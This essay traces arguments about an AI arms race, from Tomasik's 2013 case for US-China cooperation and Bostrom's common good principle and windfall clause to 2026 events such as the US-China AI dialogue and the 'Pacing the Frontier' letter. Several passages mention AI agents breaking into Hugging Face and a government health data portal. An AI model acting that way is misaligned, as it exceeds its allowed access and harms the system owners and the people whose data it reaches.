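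The argument depends less on a government takeover than Tomasik suggested. Companies have stayed in charge of AI development, but the American government has used its rivalry with China as a reason not to restrain them. Hostility between countries can therefore make AI more dangerous whether governments or companies build it.

Tomasik thought a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers. Two governments that deal with each other for years can reward cooperation and punish cheating, whereas a dozen companies would find it much harder to agree. A commenter objected that governments have "some really scary" goals. Punishment would also come too late if, as Tomasik believed, whoever built the first AGI could take over the world.

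Several commenters rejected that belief. One pointed out that the first search engine hadn't taken over the world, and that pioneers often lose to bigger, later competitors. The commenter also expected economic pressure to keep AI from staying secret for long. Tomasik replied that the first species with human-level intelligence did take over, and that an AGI could run fast enough to stay ahead. If the commenter is right, two governments would have time to discover cheating and respond, and Tomasik's hopes for cooperation are more realistic than his own view of AGI allows.

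### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held official talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they discussed AI for the first time in their regular trade negotiations. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two countries to inform each other about AI incidents. China confirmed the same arrangements the next day but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China said in November.

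The incident channel's main value is that it could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. It won't limit what either country builds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a government might send a warning when an AI agent breaks into websites in the other country. This example is realistic, given the attack on Hugging Face and Australia's statement that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

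Triolo said that before the channel can work, each government needs a system that requires its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be. They also have to be willing to use the channel, which may mean admitting to a rival that they have lost control of a powerful system. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

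Bessent described somewhat broader plans in a speech in November. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This could help both countries build safer AI. If they also shared test results, each might learn how advanced the other's AI was, and in the 2013 model that knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

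Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included the broader promise. Neither VOA nor AsiaOne mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

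Even a written agreement on human control would cover only the use of AI in war. A government could have a person approve every military order and still race to start an intelligence explosion.

The Shenzhen meeting was also a small test of Tomasik's idea that better relations would slow the race. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the two presidents holding hands and briefly hugging at their third meeting of the year. Trump's government had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier, and during the summit he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Friendly leaders may find it easier to talk about accidents, but so far their friendliness hasn't changed how much either government wants to win.

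### Should anyone talk about the race?

When Tomasik told a friend about his idea, the friend warned him that governments might take it seriously and start racing earlier, which would leave safety researchers less time. Bostrom calls this kind of danger an *information hazard*, a risk created by spreading true information. Hanson had given a related warning in 2008, that talk of a winner-take-all race could start one.

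Tomasik's evidence for the danger was the footnote by Chalmers about cadets and staff at West Point. They expected that the government would not stop advanced AI, because it would fear that a foreign power would build it first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people understood the potential consequences. The American government might see risks in its own superhuman AI, but would think a Chinese one far more dangerous.

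The footnote shows how people can hear about a danger to everyone and think first about their rivals. But the cadets and staff didn't make government policy, and they were only predicting that the government wouldn't stop AI, which is very different from deciding to speed it up.

Tomasik took the warning seriously because of the *unilateralist's curse*, an idea from a paper Bostrom wrote with two colleagues. If many people know something that might be dangerous to publish, any one of them can publish it, so the decision falls to whoever is least worried. For example, if ten people are considering whether to publish a harmful idea, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 65 percent. Tomasik suggested that if discussing the race proved too dangerous, people could promote international cooperation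 without mentioning AI, since there are plenty of other reasons to support it.

Tomasik's "gut feeling" was that open discussion wasn't too risky, partly because governments and filmgoers already knew about the idea of extremely powerful AI. This is true but doesn't quite answer his friend. The idea that might start a race is that a country a few months ahead in AI research might be able to disarm its rivals, whereas films had taught people that machines might turn against them.

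Tomasik had a better argument about timing. If governments thought about the problem decades before AGI was possible, they could negotiate without falling far behind, and they would be less likely to panic. They also couldn't develop ways to verify a treaty without knowing what technology it covered. He thought a specific warning about a race would make a more persuasive case for cooperation than a general appeal for world harmony. These were good reasons to speak up in 2013, but they depended on governments listening early. Official talks between the United States and China came only when companies were already releasing very capable systems and each government was trying to get ahead of the other.

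Tomasik also observed that analysts of ordinary arms races seldom worry that their work is dangerous. But he acknowledged that those who do worry may keep quiet.

A commenter on LessWrong asked Tomasik whether he had really published an idea while wondering whether anyone should publish it. Tomasik replied that he had first asked about it in two private conversations, where the general view was that a LessWrong post would do more good than harm. He leaned towards telling governments about the idea, but wanted a careful consensus before anyone did. Another commenter observed that nobody can warn people about the dangers of AI "without bragging of their power".

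### Whether early writing sped up the race

To show that the early writers made governments race, a historian would need evidence that their arguments influenced decisions, not only that officials had read them. Good evidence would be an internal memo or budget request that used their arguments, or an official's account of how those arguments changed a decision. The historian would also need some reason to think the government would otherwise have acted later or not at all.

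The ideas seem to have reached soldiers. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins 2022), a master's thesis by a US Army major, treats superintelligence as a military revolution. *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, adopts Bostrom's word "singleton" for a single decision-making authority and warns of a catastrophic war between those who have such an AI and those trying to build one. These works show that the ideas spread, but not that they influenced any military programme.

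The timing suggests other causes for what governments did. The United States introduced its chip controls in October 2022 and justified them mainly by China's military modernization, a concern that doesn't require believing in an intelligence explosion. The commission called for an AGI programme two years after ChatGPT, when several companies were openly trying to build AGI and officials could learn about the race from the news.

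The evidence is better for companies. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been exaggerating to tease a critic, and he was crediting Yudkowsky's work on AGI in general, not the essays on arms control. But he was one of the people who decided to start OpenAI.

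In a May 2015 email that came out in a later lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Chalmers heard the same reasoning at West Point, but about China instead of Google.

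## Bostrom on collaboration and the common good principle (2014)

In his email to Musk, Altman assumed that somebody would win the race to advanced AI and asked only who it should be. A year earlier, Bostrom had considered whether the competitors could work together and share the gains. The "Collaboration" section in chapter 14 of his *Superintelligence* (2014) runs about eight pages and ends by proposing a moral rule for developers, the *common good principle*.

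### What collaboration could achieve

Bostrom expected at least a mild race dynamic on the way to superintelligence, and possibly a severe one. A race dynamic requires only the fear of being overtaken, so even a project without rivals can be in one. He wrote that the Allies would probably have taken longer to build the atomic bomb if they hadn't wrongly believed that Germany was close.

Projects that work together have less reason to hurry, so they can develop AI more slowly and spend more on safety. They can also share ideas about how to control a superintelligence, whereas hostile rivals would keep those ideas to themselves. States that collaborate have less reason to attack each other, either to stop the leader, as Miller feared, or to pre-empt an attack by a desperate rival. Companies and universities would do much less direct damage to each other than states would, but Bostrom thought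 a race between them could be almost as bad, because he expected most of the harm to come from neglected precautions.

Bostrom also expected a broad collaboration to share the benefits of superintelligence more widely. He thought wide sharing was fair, since everyone on earth bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it. A small project run by an altruist might share everything, but Bostrom thought a large one was more likely to share widely because each sponsor would want at least a fair share, more outsiders would have friends or relatives inside the project, and the public would be more likely to have some oversight.

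A large group also gives up a smaller share of its holdings by being generous. If nine-tenths of humanity belonged to the project, members would give up no more than 10 percent of their holdings to bring everyone else up to the same level, compared with 99 percent if only 1 percent of humanity belonged. This argument is therefore weakest when a few companies in one country are building the AI. In a note, Bostrom added that oversight by a single government could be worse than none, because that country or its elite might keep all the gains.

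Collaboration doesn't remove every reason to hurry. Bostrom pointed out that a project with no competitors may still behave as if it were in a race if its leaders care little about the distant future. They may gamble on an immediate gain and neglect the risk to later generations.

Too little collaboration before an intelligence explosion can also produce an extreme amount afterwards. If the explosion is fast and nobody has cooperated beforehand, one project probably wins and becomes a singleton, which Bostrom considers a highly collaborative social order by definition. If several countries instead built the AI together, they might refuse to let it become a world government, and their old rivalries could continue. The word "collaboration" is misleading here because a global dictatorship would also count. A singleton prevents races and wars between its members but may still treat them unfairly.

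### How much safety a race destroys

Bostrom illustrated the danger with a simple version of the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which precautions reduce a team's performance. If all the teams are equally capable, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins, so Bostrom concluded that every team would take none.

Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, wrote in her notes *Superintelligence 28* (2015) that Bostrom's description was unclear. If precautions had only drawbacks, nobody would take any, even without a rival. But the winner benefits from them, because a destroyed world is worth nothing. A team taking no precautions would often accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for a more valuable world. Grace therefore noted that in many models a race leads to less safety than people would want, but not to the bare minimum.

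Which of them is right depends on what the teams know about their relative capability. Suppose two teams know they are equally capable, care only about winning safely, and would each have a 50 percent chance of building a safe AI if they won. Each then has a 25 percent chance of winning safely. A team that lowers its safety level to 49 percent is certain to win, which raises its chance of winning safely to 49 percent. Its rival can then do better by going down to 48, and the cuts continue until no safety is left, even though both teams can see that a win is becoming less likely to be safe. If neither team knows which is more capable, both can stop cutting well above zero, as in the 2013 model.

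Bostrom suggested giving teams a stake in each other's success, for example by having them invest in one another, as Hanson had recommended in 2008. He also thought the danger would fall if many teams merged into a few coalitions.

Grace's notes include comments by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who doubted that safety and speed conflict as neatly as they do in the model. Many AI researchers may care about safety, and customers may prefer companies that behave well. If developers focus on AI that works closely with people over long periods, the safer system may also be the more useful one.

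A reader in the group replied that policy should concentrate on cases where developers' incentives work against safety, even if other incentives favor it. This is sensible advice about where to put effort, but Brundage was asking how dangerous the race would be, and that depends on the kind of safety involved. Companies have found that training a language model to follow instructions makes it both easier to control and easier to sell, as Brundage would have predicted. Bostrom's model is a much better fit for precautions such as delaying a finished model for six months to check whether it is deceiving its developers, because the company earns nothing from the delay and falls behind its rivals.

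### Sharing ideas about safety

In the revised version of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Tomasik questioned the benefit of exchanging ideas. He argued that secrecy between rivals slows progress on AI itself as well as on safety, so he couldn't tell whether it does harm overall. He added that Bostrom doesn't mention this, but Bostrom conceded the point in a note at the back of the book, though not in the chapter's main text. He wrote there that sharing ideas about capability partly cancels out the benefit of sharing ideas about safety, and that the net effect may be a slight increase in the researchers' collective intelligence. Bostrom still counted reduced haste as a main benefit of collaboration, and Tomasik's objection doesn't affect that.

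An example with invented numbers shows why it matters what collaborators share. Suppose superintelligence is eight years away and a reliable way to control it is ten years away. If the collaborators share everything and work on both goes 25 percent faster, superintelligence takes 6.4 years and the method of control takes eight, so superintelligence still arrives before people can reliably control it. If they share only their safety research, both take eight years.

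Bostrom (2017) made a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He favoured openness about safety methods and a project's goals, and wanted projects to let outsiders contribute to their safety work and supervise their plans. But he worried that publishing source code and scientific results, and perhaps also revealing how capable a system is, could leave competitors closer together when advanced AI arrives, so that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

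Research on controlling AI may be hard to separate from research on making it more capable. Bostrom warns in the book that some work on control would also help to improve capability, and training language models to follow instructions improved both. A company that keeps its capability research secret can also lose talented staff. Bostrom observed in 2017 that researchers like to work where they can publish, because publishing shows other employers how good they are.

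### Why a small share might be enough

A project that credibly promises to share its winnings has less to fear from its rivals, because they lose less if it finishes first. Bostrom argued that a project could make such a promise without giving up much, because the winnings would be so large. If the visible universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one unoccupied galaxy for each living person. He thought most people would rather be sure of one galaxy than have a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies.

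This is an example of *diminishing returns*, where each addition to a person's wealth is worth less to them than the one before. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the value of wealth is its base-10 logarithm, counting what a person owns today as 1. Every tenfold increase then adds one unit of value. The winner of the race gets 10²⁰ times today's wealth, which is worth 20, while a loser keeps what they have, which is worth 0.

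| What a person is offered | Value |
|---|---|
| A 10% chance of everything | 2 |
| An equal share with 8 billion people, for certain | 10.1 |
| A thousandth of everything, for certain | 17 |
| A 90% chance of everything | 18 |
| A fifth of everything, for certain | 19.3 |

Someone with a 10 percent chance of winning should gladly accept a thousandth of the prize instead. They should accept any share that makes them more than a hundred times richer than they are now, which takes only a billionth of a billionth of the prize.

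A favourite is harder to satisfy. Someone with a 90 percent chance of winning would reject a thousandth of the prize, and anyone with slightly more than an even chance would reject an equal share with everyone on earth. But if racing brings a 40 percent risk of a disaster as bad as losing, the favourite's 90 percent chance is worth only 10.8, and a guaranteed thousandth of the prize becomes the better choice again.

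Wealth does not have diminishing returns for everyone. A person who values wealth in direct proportion to its size would consider a 10 percent chance of getting everything a hundred times better than a guaranteed thousandth. Bostrom mentioned utilitarians as an example, since a billion galaxies could support a billion times as many happy lives as one. He also noted that many people care about rank. If several people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

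Bostrom's main caveat was that returns may diminish more slowly in the future. A billionaire today doesn't live a thousand times longer than a millionaire. But if people could exist as software, a billionaire could buy a thousand times as much computing power, and perhaps a life that feels a thousand times longer, so greed would make more sense than it does now. Bostrom still expected some limits. The steps of a single life must happen in sequence, and physics limits how many sequential steps a computer of any size can carry out. He also thought most people would choose 2,000 extra years of life for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, although the gamble averages 3,000.

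The argument works better for people seeking wealth than for governments concerned about security. A country with a thousandth of the new wealth would be extremely rich by today's standards, but it would have no defence against a country that held the rest. In the two-project example, sharing makes caution more attractive because losing to a rival is less bad. Sharing won't have that effect on a government that expects the winner to take the money back. An agreement between states therefore has to protect the losers as well as give them a share of the wealth.

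### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Bostrom wanted collaboration to begin as early as possible because favourites are harder to satisfy. He relied on the veil of ignorance, the idea that people agree to fair terms more readily when they don't know which position they will end up in. In the illustration above, suppose five people have equal chances of winning. Racing is worth 4 to each of them, and a guaranteed fifth of the prize is worth 19.3. If one of them later becomes 97 percent sure of winning, racing is worth 19.4 to that person, who would rather go on alone. Returns diminish so steeply in this example that only a near-certain winner would refuse a fifth. A government that cares about rank or military security would probably refuse at much lower odds.

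Bostrom saw two problems with an early agreement. A worldwide project is hard to set up before most people take superintelligence seriously or can see how to build it. And if working together speeds up AI, early collaboration might leave less time to make it safe.

A reader in Grace's group had a more basic doubt. The reader thought everyone would support sharing in advance, but whoever gained an advantage would then refuse to share, especially with competitors and enemies. The reader saw hope only in a collaboration that began so early and was so closely intertwined that no member could cheat and seize the prize. Bostrom partly agreed. He wanted to start early because he too expected a leader to lose interest in sharing. But an early promise would not be enough. The partners would also have to arrange the work so that a leader who broke the agreement would lose something essential, for instance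 by making sure that no country held enough of the computers to finish the AI alone.

Bostrom considered how states might run a joint superintelligence project. Countries have collaborated on the particle physics laboratory CERN, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station, but none of these risked giving one member power over the others. A superintelligence project would need extremely tight control, and its scientists might have to live in isolation until it ended, with a single carefully checked channel to the outside world. Bostrom thought this level of security might be almost unattainable when he wrote, but that better lie detection and surveillance could make it feasible later in the century. He also noted that spreading staff over many places could help a project survive a military attack, but would make leaks, defections and kidnappings harder to prevent.

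Another of Grace's readers, a software developer, feared that an international project would run late, go over budget and produce faulty code. In this reader's experience, the best software comes from small teams whose members know each other well. The reader suggested that one team write the program while teams from elsewhere check it for mistakes. Bostrom's plan allows this, because it calls for many people to have a say in the project's aims but doesn't require them all to write the code. He wrote that, in principle, all of humanity could sponsor a project that employed one scientist. Other countries could also use the outside teams to check that the program served the agreed aims. But those teams would learn how to build a superintelligence, so each country would have to trust the others not to use that knowledge.

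Brundage objected that a highly secret international project makes less sense if AI improves through many small steps. Bostrom had partly allowed for this. He expected that a slow transition would not produce a single dominant winner, and that countries which had cooperated beforehand would then probably continue to do so. His sealed laboratory has become less realistic, however, because companies have improved AI through a series of public releases, using thousands of employees and enormous data centres. Governments that wanted a secret joint project would have to take over a large part of an existing industry.

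### What the principle requires

Bostrom proposed a moral norm, the common good principle, which he preferred for the time being because it needed no formal agreement and wouldn't speed up AI. It holds that developers should build superintelligence only "for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve "widely shared ethical ideals". Individuals and organizations could adopt the norm voluntarily, and governments could later write it into laws and treaties.

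Bostrom explains in a note that, under the principle, developers should give due consideration to animals and to any digital minds that can have experiences, and shouldn't replace the wider community's moral views with their own. The principle permits private ownership of superintelligent systems, as long as society chooses its ownership rules to benefit everyone, not just whoever built the first system.

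Bostrom doesn't say who decides whether a project benefits humanity. An American company could claim that its victory would protect free societies, and a Chinese company could claim that its victory would prevent American domination. Both could sincerely sign the common good principle and then race each other. He also doesn't say which ideals are shared widely enough to count, or what should happen when they conflict. Most people value both freedom and safety, but they disagree about how much surveillance is acceptable. He names nobody who would stop a developer from breaking the principle. Bostrom recognizes that the principle is vague and says people will eventually have to turn it into "specific verifiable requirements".

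Bostrom made a more precise proposal for companies, which he called a *windfall clause*. A company would distribute its profits in the usual way up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above it among all of humanity. With that ceiling, an annual profit of $3 trillion would give each of the world's 8 billion people $250. States could similarly promise to share any output that took one country above 90 percent of the world economy.

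Bostrom thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, because any particular company is extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling. That makes the promise easy to sign, but it becomes easier to break as a company approaches a trillion dollars in profit, because its investors could gain more by cancelling it and the company would have more political power to resist enforcement. Bostrom said the guarantee was valuable only insofar as people could trust the commitments.

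*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a policy under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe described the policy as serving Bostrom's principle in a talk also titled *The Windfall Clause* (2019). One difficulty is that investors might choose companies that haven't signed, since those companies could pay them more, and a responsible company could then fall behind because of its generosity. If every leading company signed, none would have this disadvantage.

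A windfall clause also requires no restraint. Everyone receives a payment, whether they developed AI carefully, raced, or did nothing. The promise reduces what a rival stands to lose, but gives it no reason to obey a safety rule. A stronger bargain would offer benefits only to those who comply, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Under a similar AI agreement, countries that accepted inspections and limits on training could receive advanced systems for medicine and industry, and would lose access if they cheated. Countries that are behind would have a good reason to sign. The leader would have less reason, because it already has the technology, and would want restraint or security from the others in return.

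In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom later proposed another way to share the gains from AGI, by letting people around the world invest in the companies that develop it. One reader objected that the plan would still legitimize an enormous windfall for a small group of people who, in the reader's opinion, had made the world more dangerous. The phrase "for the benefit of all" leaves room for this disagreement because it could arguably cover both selling shares to anyone who can afford them and giving everyone an equal payment, although the two would distribute wealth very differently.

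Bostrom's later work also makes it less clear who should hold power. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, recommended stronger international cooperation, but said it might also be worth choosing a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, so that this actor could stabilize the world if cooperation failed. The actor could promise to serve everyone, but nobody else could enforce the promise.

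### Asilomar and OpenAI's charter

In January 2017, researchers and company leaders met at Asilomar in California for a conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on large-scale risks. They agreed on 23 principles for AI. The last, titled "Common Good", is almost the same as Bostrom's, but adds that superintelligence should benefit humanity "rather than one state or organization". This rules out a national monopoly more clearly than Bostrom's version. Another principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. In 2018, California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the Asilomar principles. Bostrom had hoped that voluntary promises to follow the norm would lead to law, but the resolution imposed no duties on anyone.

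OpenAI went further in its April 2018 charter. It promised to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

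If several companies made and kept this promise, they would have much less reason to rush, because a company that fell behind would help the leader instead of taking more risks. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough, careful enough and committed to the right values. Companies have good reason to doubt their competitors on all these points, as Altman had doubted Google.

OpenAI also tried something like a windfall clause. In 2019 it created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, with any further profit going to OpenAI's nonprofit. In October 2025, when enormous profits had become easier to imagine, OpenAI replaced the limits with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 percent. The nonprofit may receive more under the new arrangement if profits are moderate, since it no longer has to wait for investors to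 reach their limit. But it will probably receive much less if profits are extreme, which is the case Bostrom designed the clause for.

### Pacing the frontier in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

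The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the statement and many of the reactions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. By one count on the first evening, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. These small minorities included several of the people who run the research.

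The statement closely fits Bostrom's account of the race dynamic. Its signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Altman said that developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Geoff Penington, a signatory at OpenAI, mentioned competition law as an obstacle, which Bostrom's chapter leaves out. The law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to limit what they produce, so an agreement to slow down could look like a cartel unless the government approves it.

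But the statement covers only part of the common good principle. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, but did not say how to divide the gains or protect whoever ends up behind. Researchers at a Chinese laboratory who read it would have a reason to fear uncontrolled AI, but no assurance about what would happen if the Americans won.

Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the statement for understating the danger. He objected that its talk of realizing AI's "potential" treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care, and he doubted that security measures would be any use against machines that keep improving themselves. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought this was why so many senior people had signed. Bostrom similarly offered a vague formulation as a starting point. In both cases the difficulty comes later, when the people who agreed on the words have to agree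 on what they require.

By September, lawmakers wanted the companies to act without waiting for Washington. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the leading laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing and to work together until safety research had clearly overtaken the race for capability. The employees, by contrast, had asked the government to build the means of coordination. Each side had good reason to want the other's help, because companies can't easily bind foreign rivals or set aside competition law, and state legislators have no power to negotiate with China.

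Amodei made a more specific proposal on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026), he wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Bostrom's principle lacks a way to verify that companies are being careful, and a company's rivals have little reason to believe its own account. Outside evaluators could begin to provide that verification.

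The two companies started with the step that required the least sacrifice. An evaluator may find problems, but doesn't by itself oblige a company to give up its lead. Coordinating the pace would, and there was less agreement on that. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. The veil of ignorance had also thinned by then, because the companies could compare one another's models on public tests, so each had a fair idea of what it would lose by stopping.

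On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Robust Internal Control* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) reported that it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

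The accord brings together most of America's leading developers, which Bostrom's principle never did, and auditors could give them some confidence in each other's precautions. But its reported terms don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, and they bind no Chinese company. Washington and Beijing had just agreed to a separate dialogue on AI, which sets no limits either. If one of the six companies built a superintelligence first, the accord's reported terms would not require it to share the benefits with the other five, let alone with everyone else.
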